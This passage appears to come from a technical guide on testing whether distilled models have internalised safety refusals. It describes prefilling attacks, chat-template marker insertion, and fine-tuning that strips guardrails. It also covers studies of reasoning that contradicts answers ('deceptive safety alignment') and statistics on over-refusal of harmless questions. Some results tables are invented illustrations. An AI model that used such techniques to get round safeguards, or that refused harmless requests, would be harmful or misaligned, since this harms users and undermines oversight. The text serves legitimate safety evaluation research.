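| Refusals only | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from a harmful passage at varied points | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The second model had learned to recover, but less reliably when the harmful passage came somewhere new. If a tester had tried only the start of the answer, the second and third models would have looked equally good. In the model trained only on refusals, a refusal earlier in the answer gave no protection against harmful text later on.

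In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse after harmful openings while randomly removing the refusal direction, the usual internal signal for refusing, from their activations, so that recovery would depend less on it. This cut attack success by about 95% across four model families and six kinds of attack. The harmful openings in training were all 20 to 25 tokens long, so lengths well outside that range would be the most informative to test.

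### When recovery is itself a template

Recovery examples can teach a student a new refusal template. A student trained on harmful fragments followed by the same refusal sentence may learn to produce that sentence whenever an answer looks like those fragments. It would pass a standard prefilling test because it could refuse partway through an answer, but its refusals would depend no more on harm than before.

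The simplest check is to vary the interruption point. The tester can start the answer with openings shorter and longer than any in the training data, and place some of them after a partial refusal or several sentences of harmless background. If a student recovers 95% of the time after 20 harmful tokens, but only 50% of the time when the same tokens follow a harmless paragraph, its recovery depends heavily on their position. If the teacher drops only from 96% to 91% on the same texts, a general increase in difficulty does not explain most of the student's drop.

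The test also needs harmless requests, because a student may break off a harmless chemistry explanation when the fixed opening contains a numbered list and an alarming word, both common in its recovery examples. To check for this, the tester can compare matching harmful and harmless answers interrupted at the same point, as the two-by-two test does with matching requests.

It also helps to read everything the student writes after the interruption, because it may decline in one sentence and then resume the harmful answer. A correction that identifies what is dangerous in the text so far is mildly encouraging. As with ordinary refusals, though, the student's explanation matters less than which answers it stops.

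### Recognising harm without refusing

A failed prefilling test is just as easy to misread. In experiments separate from the two-by-two test described earlier, Kwon began chat models' replies with a short opening that agreed to the request and measured how often the models still refused. On 100 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 3% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 98% to 24% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 100% to 15% for Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate ranged from 0% to 37% across six different openings, so a test that uses only one opening can be misleading.

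Even when the models complied, their activations still indicated that the requests were harmful. Kwon used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to score each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled after prefilling scored 0.975 on average, compared with 0.055 for harmless ones. Those that Phi-3-medium fulfilled scored 0.96.

Prefilling could not have lowered these scores. The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the fixed opening, and in this kind of model later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. The result does show that the model complied despite a strong internal signal of harm. A probe that read activations within the answer could give different scores, because those activations depend on the opening.

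The signal still had some influence when the opening was weaker. When the opening did not commit the model to helping, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. In a random pair of one refused and one unrefused request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on which layer the probe read, compared with 50% by chance. The length of the request and the number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance. With only 70 requests and no control for topic, this is moderate evidence that recognising harm affects refusal and that a strong opening overrides that effect.

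Kwon then asked whether prefilling switches off a safety mechanism or draws on the model's habit of continuing text. The experiment blocked attention from the early words of the answer back to the fixed opening, which removed the opening's direct influence on those words. A control blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B chat model, blocking the opening cut harmful content from 51% to 18% of answers and raised refusal from 3% to 24%. The control left harmful content at 50%.

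The pretrained base model had no safety training to switch off, yet blocking its attention to the opening cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A 7B base model gave similar results. Most of the opening's effect therefore comes from ordinary text continuation, which works the same way in a recipe or a short story. Safety training mainly affects what happens once that effect weakens. The chat model often returned to refusing, while the base model's answers deteriorated. The experiment does not explain every successful prefill, because it could not affect the first word after the opening and the return to refusing was not clear in the 7B chat model.

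These results limit what a failed test can show. A student may recognise harm and still continue a harmful answer, because recognition has too little influence on what it writes. A student that memorised a refusal template may also recognise harm, since its starting model could have acquired that ability before distillation. In both cases, failure shows a weak link between recognition and action. It is evidence of memorisation only if the student's curve follows the template control's and other tests, such as rewording, also indicate memorisation.

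Zhang and colleagues inserted the chat-template marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer. After 500 harmful tokens, the marker raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from about 1% or less to between 79% and 94%, depending on the benchmark. The model could still refuse, but mostly at a point that looked like the start of a reply. A distilled DeepSeek student refused less reliably when given the marker, even though a probe on its activations there detected almost all of the harmful answers. A memorised refusal could also return at the marker, so the template control needs the same test.

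### Moving the decision into an explicit assessment

Early tokens strongly influence the rest of an answer, so *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately puts a safety decision at the start. It trained models on harmful and harmless multi-turn conversations to write an assessment of the user's intent, then a label to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. In one version, a simple rule rewarded the model if its final label matched whether the conversation was known to be harmful or harmless and a reply followed.

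The average share of safe answers across five tests with harmful conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Over-refusal on the safe requests in XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

The researchers measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the same model before training at each position in a fixed answer. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment normally appears, peaked near the decision's usual position, and then faded. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that answer came from a model that had not been told to write an assessment, and the text at the peak contained no decision.

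Changing the label directly is a better test. Ma and colleagues replaced the label, meaning the written assessment and decision, in 104 harmful conversations and let the model write the reply. When the label was set to refuse, even the untrained models gave only safe replies. Setting it to comply made the untrained models much less safe, while the trained models remained much safer than the untrained ones. The label therefore influences the reply, but training also made replies safer independently of the label. A tester can use the same swap on a student model to see whether its written decision affects its answer.

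The researchers also forced replies to begin with a refusal decision followed by the first k tokens of a harmful reply. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a few of these tokens. Trained Llama's safety declined gradually, but trained Qwen3 barely stayed safe for longer than its untrained version. An explicit decision can thus control the start of a reply without protecting the rest of it. Early text in the reasoning can also affect refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether students of DeepSeek-R1 refused some requests depended on the first sentence of their reasoning.

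## Testing students that reason before they refuse

Some students write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may show a tester why the student refused, but a student can also memorise paragraphs about policy and harm, just as it can memorise a stock apology.

Developers usually train such students with deliberative alignment, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced. A developer gives a reasoning model a request together with the text of a safety policy. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer, and a reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples. The developer then deletes the policy from the examples and trains a model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that model has to learn the policy's content from the reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually follows, with rewards for answers that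 fit the policy.

OpenAI used this method on its own reasoning models. When the reasoning comes from a stronger teacher, the method is a form of distillation. *STAR-1* (2025) describes an open version, with a policy for each of eight categories of harm and 41,000 requests matched to those policies.

### Safety reasoning as a template

Reasoning that always goes through the same steps is easy to memorise. The *SAVeR²* method (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first teaches a model a standard sequence: assess the request, identify the harmful intent, justify that judgement, refuse, and suggest something safer. A student could learn to write these steps whenever a request looks dangerous, without the steps affecting its decision.

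Standard benchmarks do not reveal the difference. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) trained four reasoning models on safe responses to disguised harmful requests. They used several sets of responses, with different kinds of reasoning or none. They then measured how often the models complied with 50 harmful requests, sent plainly and under two kinds of attack, and how often they refused 150 harmless requests from XSTest. The table shows the results averaged over the four models.

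| Reasoning in the training data | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.8% | 2.0% |
| Long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| Checklist of eight harm categories | 4.2% | 9.4% |
| No reasoning, one fixed refusal | 31.5% | 4.8% |

The long reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, using an improved prompt that told it to look for risks and refuse firmly. The checklist reasoning came from GPT-4o, so the two differed in teacher as well as in form. The checklist worked about as well as the long reasoning, so you cannot tell from a low harmful compliance rate which of the two a student has learned. The fixed refusal was unreliable, with harmful compliance ranging from 1.3% in one model to 63.3% in another.

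### Three tests on one pair of requests

Suppose a user asks for help transcribing a few pages of a handwritten diary. In one version of the request, the diary is his own. In the other, it belongs to his sister, who has asked him not to read it. Only this fact differs, and neither version contains an alarming word. The teacher's policy protects private information, so the teacher should help with the first request and decline the second.

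The tester sends each version 20 times because the student may reason differently each time. Repeating it shows whether the student refuses reliably or only by chance.

In the changed-fact test, a student that has learned the policy should change both its reasoning and its answer when the diary's owner changes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which someone who reads the reasoning on the original question should be able to predict the answer to the altered one. The student passes if it reasons that the diary is the user's own, so nobody else's privacy is at stake, but not if it only remarks that diaries are sensitive. The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the ink, to see how much the answers vary after any edit.

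The agreement test checks whether each answer matches the conclusion of the reasoning before it. The table gives invented results for the teacher, the student and a template control, which is a model trained on the same requests as the student but with one fixed passage of safety reasoning before every refusal.

| Refusals in 20 samples | Teacher | Student | Template control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own diary, reasoning favours refusal | 0 | 1 | 12 |
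| Own diary, answer refuses | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Sister's diary, reasoning favours refusal | 19 | 18 | 14 |
| Sister's diary, answer refuses | 19 | 13 | 14 |

The student's reasoning favours refusal in 17 more samples when the diary is the sister's. The student actually refuses in only 12 more, so at least five of its answers contradict its reasoning. It has learned to recognise the problem but does not act on it reliably. The control's answers always match its reasoning, but both are almost the same whoever owns the diary. A test that checked only whether answers match reasoning would therefore rank the control above the student.

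One pair is weak evidence, however many samples the tester takes from it. A reliable test needs many pairs from different categories of harm, with each pair counted as one observation.

### Measuring contradictions

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning is safe but its answer isn't, or the reverse, in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. They counted reasoning as safe if at least one sentence recognised the harm and used that as grounds to refuse or redirect, or if a safety classifier rated the whole reasoning text safe. They used the same classifier to rate the answer. On StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests, the two ratings conflicted in 23.64% of responses from a Llama student of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters and 26.20% from a Qwen student with 14 billion. The rate was zero for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It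 was only 2.56% for another distilled Qwen student, so distillation doesn't always make such conflicts common.

The researchers call such conflicts deceptive, but they need not involve intent to deceive. Their measure combines two failures that a tester should report separately. The first is a refusal after reasoning that was heading towards compliance, which suggests a habit of refusing that does not depend on the reasoning. The second is a harmful answer after reasoning that favoured refusal, which suggests that the student has learned to write safety reasoning but not to follow it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a possible internal sign of the second failure. In poorly aligned reasoning models, a signal predictive of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer.

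Some developers now train students directly for agreement between their reasoning and their answers. Sun and colleagues reward reasoning that explicitly assesses safety and answers that are consistent with that reasoning, as scored by another language model. A student trained this way should do well on the agreement test, so its results on the changed-fact test are more informative.

### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

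A model's reasoning and answer can agree because both follow from a decision it had effectively made before it wrote anything. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) test this possibility most thoroughly, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. In four open reasoning models from the Qwen, Olmo, Phi and GPT-OSS families, they could predict most final decisions from activations at the first token of reasoning.

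They then measured how much the rest of the reasoning mattered. For each request they sampled eight pieces of reasoning, cut each one short at several points, and generated eight answers from each cut. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the remaining uncertainty is

4q(1 − q)

This measure equals 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely and 0 when every answer makes the same decision. The average was already below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning. A request with a 95% chance of one outcome would score 0.19.

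Early certainty is not a problem if the request is easy. But when the researchers turned reasoning off, the majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. With reasoning on, none of the four models did better on both harmful and harmless requests.

The researchers also looked for places where the reasoning seemed to swing from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse. Such swings appeared in 15% to 34% of the samples. They generated 100 answers from the text before each swing and 100 from the text after it. Between 71% and 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the decision, although 100 answers are too few to detect small effects. The significant effects were nearly all in the expected direction.

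Other evidence suggests that written reasoning has more influence. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that interfering with the activations of a distilled DeepSeek student overturned 39% of its refusals when its written reasoning stayed in place, but 70% when the reasoning was absent. This is compatible with the earlier evidence, because a refusal may be settled early and still depend on the written reasoning to persist.

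*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) reports that reasoning on 1,000 harmful requests usually stayed safe, but when it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too. The reasoning may have caused the harmful answer, or the same difficult requests may have led to both. Research outside safety suggests that reasoning can justify a decision the model has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict, before models began to reason, whether they would use a software tool. When the researchers altered that decision inside the model, the reasoning often justified the new choice.

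A tester can check whether a particular student's reasoning affects its answers by swapping the reasoning between two requests. In the diary example, the tester places the reasoning about the user's own diary after the request about the sister's diary, and vice versa. If the answers change to match the swapped reasoning, the reasoning affects them. If they still match the request, the student is deciding from the request itself. That may be safer, but it makes the written reasoning a poor explanation of the refusal.

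### Seven teachers and six students

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) is the broadest study of deliberative alignment as distillation. The seven teachers were the reasoning model QwQ-32B and six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The six students were released chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The teachers were given the policies and generated reasoning and answers for the *STAR-1* requests. The students were trained on this output without the policies. Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the students on harmful requests from DAN, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT.

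Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training requests, but they did not reliably produce safer students. One likely reason is that a safety classifier removed harmful responses before training, which would have eliminated much of the difference between the teachers' training data. The choice of teacher mattered more for general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on mathematics and knowledge questions after training on the smallest teacher's reasoning. A tester therefore can't infer a student's safety from its teacher's, and should check whether a weak teacher has damaged the student in other ways.

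The researchers also sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For many requests that had received an unsafe answer in a single sample, most of the eight responses were safe. The students could often refuse these requests but did not do so consistently.

Scoring each request only by the majority of its eight answers would make such a student look safer than it is. If it has a 20% chance of fulfilling any harmful request, it gives mostly unsafe answers to only about 1% of requests, but a user who tries the same request eight times has an 83% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. As with reworded requests, the tester should report how consistent the answers to each request are, to separate unreliable refusals from gaps in coverage.

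### Are the unsafe answers left over from the original model?

Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that the distilled student's unsafe answers come from behaviour it had before distillation. They fed each response to both the original and the distilled student and averaged the KL divergence between their token probabilities. The average was lower for unsafe responses, meaning that the distilled student was behaving more like the original student. They published this comparison for only one student, with half a billion parameters, and only on DAN.

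Answer length could produce the same result. Suppose the two versions differ by 1.0 per token in safety reasoning, which the original student never learned to write, and by 0.2 per token in ordinary text. A response with 300 tokens of reasoning and a 30-token refusal averages (300 × 1.0 + 30 × 0.2) / 330, or 0.93. The same reasoning followed by a 600-token harmful answer averages (300 × 1.0 + 600 × 0.2) / 900, or 0.47. The unsafe response looks closer to the original student only because it contains more ordinary text. Comparing the reasoning alone, or safe and unsafe responses of equal length, would remove this effect.

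Other results in the study suggest that the measure picks up more than safety. When the researchers used it to choose, from eight responses, the one furthest from the original student, harmful compliance fell by between 17% and 32% relative to its previous level, depending on the benchmark. But scores also fell by 30% on mathematics and 36% on knowledge questions, possibly because the method favours unusual text in general. After reinforcement learning, the same selection made students less safe on two of the three benchmarks.

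A second measure did better. It compares the two versions' internal activations at the last token of a response instead of averaging over the whole text. Choosing the least similar response cut harmful compliance by 28% to 35%, with losses of 8% on mathematics and 11% on knowledge. The method still worked after reinforcement learning. This is better evidence that unsafe responses resemble the original student's behaviour, but it does not show where those responses came from.

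Neither selection method helped much with models that had ordinary instruction tuning. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the uncertainty may be a by-product of adding reasoning. That is plausible, but the length explanation predicts the same result for the KL measure, because ordinary chat answers contain no distinctive safety reasoning to raise the average.

The teacher's reasoning can also cause failures. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often rejected a harmful request but hesitated over its harmless-looking framing, such as a role the user had asked it to play. Removing examples with this hesitation, after removing those with other faults, cut one student's harmful compliance from 45% to 21%, so those extra failures came from the training data rather than the original student.

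A direct test would send the same requests repeatedly to the student before and after distillation. If the unsafe answers are left over from the original student, they should mostly occur on requests that it also fulfilled. The tester can also measure how close the unsafe answers are to an unrelated model with the same vocabulary. If they are as close to that model as to the original student, they are probably ordinary text. Until someone runs such tests, the explanation remains a reasonable hypothesis.

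### Over-refusal in students that reason

Students that reason can still refuse harmless questions. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, asked models to label short everyday situations "wrong" or "not wrong", such as telling a frightened younger brother that the dentist will hurt. Four reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused an average of 32.00% of these questions, with individual rates ranging from 15.7% to 49.8%. Instruction-tuned models refused 0.52%.

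The refusals did not correspond to harm either. When the prompt told the four students to ignore human morality or treat bad actions as acceptable, each refused less often, with an average of about 21%.

Some of these refusals may be failures to give one of the two permitted labels. Another reasoning model in the study, trained on worked solutions, had a refusal rate of 100% with no examples in the prompt and 0% with five, which looks more like trouble with the format than moral caution. Distillation may also not explain the whole gap, because the four DeepSeek students started from general or mathematical base models, according to Pathmanathan and Huang, rather than from the instruction-tuned models in the comparison. The students also learned general reasoning rather than a safety policy, so the result is a reason to test deliberatively aligned students for over-refusal but doesn't measure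 how much they over-refuse.

Ri and colleagues tested models trained on safety reasoning. They used difficult requests, so the rates are higher than on standard benchmarks. Training on 1,000 *STAR-1* examples cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%. Olmo and Phi models started from different rates and finished close to Qwen, with harmful compliance of 36% to 39% and over-refusal of 45% to 50%. The same data had the opposite effect on gpt-oss-20b, which refused more than Qwen before training. Its harmful compliance rose from 26.5% to 71.7%, and its over-refusal fell from 44.9% to 14.8%.

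## Measuring how quickly further training weakens refusals

All the tests so far leave the student's parameters unchanged. A company that adopts a student may train it further on its own customer records or code, and the guardrail has to keep working afterwards. Further training also tests how robust the refusals are. If they rest on a single choice at the start of the answer, a small change to the student's parameters could reverse that choice. Refusals that depend on recognising harm throughout the answer might take more training to undo. This is a hypothesis, and further training easily weakens refusals even in released models with extensive safety training.

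### Drawing a dose curve

The tester makes copies of each comparison model and trains them on increasing amounts of ordinary data, for example 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 everyday instructions with helpful answers. The data contain no harmful requests or refusals. At each amount, the tester measures harmful compliance, over-refusal and general ability, and plots all three against the number of examples.

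General ability matters because a model damaged by further training may stop refusing but also be unable to help anyone. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 open models withstand further training and other modifications. When they looked only for the most harmful result, one run cut Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted only runs in which a model lost at most a tenth of its original score.

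Measuring only before and after training can also mislead. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out that a model that stays safe for 400 training steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They measure the area under a curve:

resistance = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

Here t is the training step. The safety score is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, so a tester studying refusals would use the refusal rate instead. Multiplying safety by capability stops a model from scoring well just because it has broken down. One version of Llama 3, hardened against tampering, averaged 0.917 for safety over the run but 0.144 for capability, and came last of 11 models. Some models recovered temporarily during training, so a single measurement could be unrepresentative. The area doesn't show which score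 fell, so testers should plot both.

A separate condition uses harmful data, in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. This directly trains the model not to refuse, whereas ordinary data tests whether refusals survive training that doesn't target them. The work needs a secure environment, and the tester should delete the trained copies afterwards. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics substantially weakened refusals in two chat models, though less than harmful data did.

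The harmful condition is less useful for telling a guardrail from a template, because nearly every model fails it. Hossain and colleagues tried nine modifications, and under the most damaging one, all 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness on a 0-to-1 scale while keeping most of their ability.

### Comparing the doses at which refusals halve

In the invented example below, three models start with the same refusal rate on harmful requests and keep at least 95% of their general ability throughout.

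| Ordinary examples | Student before distillation | Distilled student | Template control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| 30 | 93% | 57% | 48% |
| 40 | 92% | 48% | 40% |
| 100 | 84% | 24% | 20% |
| 400 | 48% | 12% | 10% |

Refusals halve after 400 further training examples in the student before distillation, after 40 in the distilled student and after 30 in the template control. Distillation made the student's refusals about ten times easier to remove, although an ordinary benchmark would show no change. The distilled student's curve is also close to the control's, as it would be if the student had memorised a template.

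Recently learned behaviour may fade faster than older behaviour, so refusals could halve early even if the student has internalised the guardrail. The tester can check this by teaching the starting model an unrelated skill with the same number of examples. If ordinary training erodes the refusals much faster than the skill, recency can't fully explain the early halving. The amount of safety training also matters, because a template repeated 10,000 times may outlast a guardrail learned from 200 examples, but the control already receives the same amount as the student.

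The difference between 40 and 30 examples is too small to interpret from one run. Suppose the tester repeats the run with five random selections of ordinary data. Refusals halve after 22 to 78 examples in the distilled student, 15 to 61 in the control and 260 to 610 in the starting model. The starting model's refusals clearly last longer, but the ranges for the other two mostly overlap. Using the same five selections for every model, in the same order, keeps an unusual selection from affecting only one of them.

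The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, also has to match. If the distilled student trained at a higher rate than the starting model, its refusals could fade faster for that reason alone. The same rate may still change one model more than another, so the tester should check that all the models learned the ordinary task about equally well. Repeating the comparison at a few learning rates would show whether the ranking holds. Hossain and colleagues instead tuned the settings separately for each model and kept the most harmful result. That works for estimating the worst a determined attacker could do, but it makes it harder to tell whether differences between models come from how they learned to refuse.

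### What ordinary training does to released models

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two sets of everyday instructions, and had a GPT-4 judge rate the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. Fraud and malware were among the categories where safety fell most in both models, so a dose curve averaged over all harms can hide an early failure in one of them.

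Newer and larger models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that training on Dolly substantially increased the harmfulness of Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The two models reached 0.20 and 0.22 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing distilled students. Guo and colleagues compared the released versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with copies they had trained on either 256 safety examples or about 10,000 refusals written by GPT-4o. The copies trained on the refusals are in effect GPT-4o's distilled students. They then trained every version on 100 to 5,000 Alpaca examples, either updating all the parameters or using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of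 added parameters. The table shows compliance with harmful requests, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, all parameters | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
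| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 refusals | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

When further training updated all the parameters, 100 examples raised harmful compliance to at least 59.6% in every version. That was too many examples to separate the models well, and the study didn't try fewer. The models differed more with LoRA, but their ranking depended on the number of examples. The released Llama complied less often than the copy trained on 10,000 refusals after 100 examples, but more often after 5,000.

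These figures are also harder to interpret when training reduces general ability. With all parameters trained on 100 examples, the released Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. That is a loss of a fifth, twice what Hossain and colleagues allowed on a harder version of the test. Qwen lost only about 6%, so it provides better evidence that refusals can disappear while ability remains. After 5,000 examples, the three Llama versions scored 28% to 31%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so their harmful compliance at that point provides little evidence about their guardrails.

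Guo and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training weakens other skills as quickly. The most useful case is Qwen's recall of a set of news articles, because training had clearly improved it, from 32.1 to 39.4. After further training on 100 ordinary examples, the score was still 37.9, so the model kept most of what it had recently learned. Llama's accuracy on science questions fell further, from 90.9% to 77.4%, but it had scored 92.6% before the science training, so this wasn't a newly learned skill. The loss of refusals therefore doesn't seem to be explained only by their having been learned recently, though one good comparison is weak evidence.

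### Why fragility counts only by comparison

The main objection to this test is that well-trained models also lose their refusals quickly. Further training on 100 ordinary examples undid most of the safety training that Meta and Alibaba had given their released Llama and Qwen models. A student that loses its refusals just as fast may therefore have copied its teacher perfectly. Rapid loss is evidence of memorisation only if the teacher or the starting model keeps its refusals much longer under the same training.

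Testers often can't run this test on the teacher because its parameters are private. Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, but they control the settings and may add their own safety data. Without the teacher, testers have to compare the student with the starting model and the template control. This comparison can show that distillation made refusals more fragile, but not how fragile the teacher's refusals were.

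Hossain and colleagues found that the released chat versions of Qwen3 generally ended up less harmful than their pretrained bases, while those of Llama 3 tended to end up more harmful. The Llama chat models refused about as often as their bases but seemed to give better answers, and StrongREJECT scores better answers higher. Dose curves should therefore use willingness to comply as the main measure, as in the other tests.

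### How durability tests go wrong

Small choices in a test can make a safeguard look far more durable than it is. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two methods for building safeguards that survive further training. RepNoise tries to remove the information that a model needs for harmful answers, and TAR tries to remove dangerous biological knowledge. Neither method distils refusals, but the same test choices could distort a student's dose curve.

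The original RepNoise test always used the training data in the same order. When Qi, Wei and colleagues shuffled the data and repeated the test five times, the worst runs at two of the learning rates were almost as harmful as runs on the unprotected model. With TAR, too, at least one of the five runs in each of three repeated tests recovered more than 60% accuracy on biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. Different training software also changed the results, even when the nominal settings matched, so every model on a dose curve should be trained with the same code.

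The format of the test questions also affected the scores. An early version of TAR scored about 25% in a plain question format but over 45% when the questions used the model's chat template and the evaluators read the whole answer. The model still had the knowledge, but the plain format had not detected it.

Side effects are also easy to miss. Both versions of the TAR model scored below 5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with 74.4% for the original model. The later version also often answered basic biology questions with nonsense. A student model with similar damage could also appear to have durable refusals.

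Averages can hide the most serious failures. TAR's developers reported a mean over 28 training attacks, 20 of which used the same dataset with different settings. Two attacks of another type broke the protection but carried little weight in the mean. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend emphasising the worst case, which a dose curve can show if it plots every run as well as the average.

### Whether training breaks the path from recognition to refusal

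Guo and colleagues argue that safety training mainly connects a model's existing recognition of harm to a refusal. On this account, ordinary training disrupts the connection, which they call routing, but leaves the recognition largely intact. That would explain why refusals disappear so easily and are easy to restore.

The researchers first measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the parameters. For a small step of size α in one direction, the KL divergence between the old and new refusal behaviour is approximately

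D ≈ ½ λ α²

where λ is the sensitivity in that direction. They estimated the largest λ in each part of the network from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals. Safety training reduced it about a hundredfold in most layers. After 100 ordinary examples, λ rose 11.2-fold in one component of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a skill at science questions. By the formula, the same small step in the most sensitive direction would then disturb refusals about 11 times as much.

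This doesn't show that the sensitivity caused the failure. The estimate uses the gradient of a refusal's log-probability, which tends to grow as the refusal becomes less likely, just as unlikely tokens produce larger updates during training. Some of the rise may therefore result from losing the refusals. The concentration of the rise in the last layers is more informative, because a general drop in refusals wouldn't obviously produce it.

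Next, the researchers applied the model's output layer to its activations at every earlier layer, to see which first token of the reply each layer favoured. They subtracted the highest score among a set of compliance tokens from the highest among a set of refusal tokens. In the safety-trained model, the top refusal token scored higher near the output. After ordinary training, the refusal score still rose through the layers, so something that favoured refusal had survived, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

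Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the safety-trained model into the weakened one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the difference between the two models' refusal margins. The model computes its first token directly from that activation, so copying it almost guarantees the safety-trained model's choice, wherever the damage occurred. Guo and colleagues nevertheless take the result as evidence that the final layer is the main cause. Copying activations at earlier layers is more informative about where the models diverge, and its effect was smaller and grew with depth.

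The routing account is plausible, and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also distinguishes losing safe behaviour from losing information about harm. But scores for refusal tokens measure what a model is about to write, so testing whether it still recognises harm requires measuring its harmfulness direction.

### Counting the safe examples that restore refusals

The reverse test measures how many refusals of harmful requests the weakened copies must be trained on to restore their refusal rate. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, 10 safety examples reduced harmful compliance to 0% after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 ordinary ones.

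Recovery this fast fits the idea that the model still recognises harm, but it also fits the idea that the model memorised a template, because a stock refusal is easy to relearn. The study had no comparison with a model that had never learned to refuse. If that model also reached 0% after 10 examples, those examples would have been enough to teach refusal from scratch. The researchers also did not measure over-refusal during recovery, so some of the restored models may have refused harmless requests. After recovery from 5,000 examples with all parameters trained, the two models that had learned from 10,000 refusals lost 11 and 13 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

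Guo and colleagues also restored some refusals without training, by starting each answer with an apology. This cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in the weakened Llama trained on 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one trained on 10,000 refusals. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so that knowledge must have survived the further training. But base models with no safety training also tend to continue a refusal once it has started, as the earlier prefilling experiments showed, so the apology could have worked even if no safety knowledge had survived.

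Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion for whether training has removed an ability. If the ability returns after training on unrelated data, the model never lost it. Models trained with RepNoise failed this check, because training on 100 harmless examples largely restored their harmful answers. Training on refusals of harmful requests doesn't meet the criterion, since that data is related to the guardrail, but a tester can get closer to it by restoring refusals in one category and testing the others.

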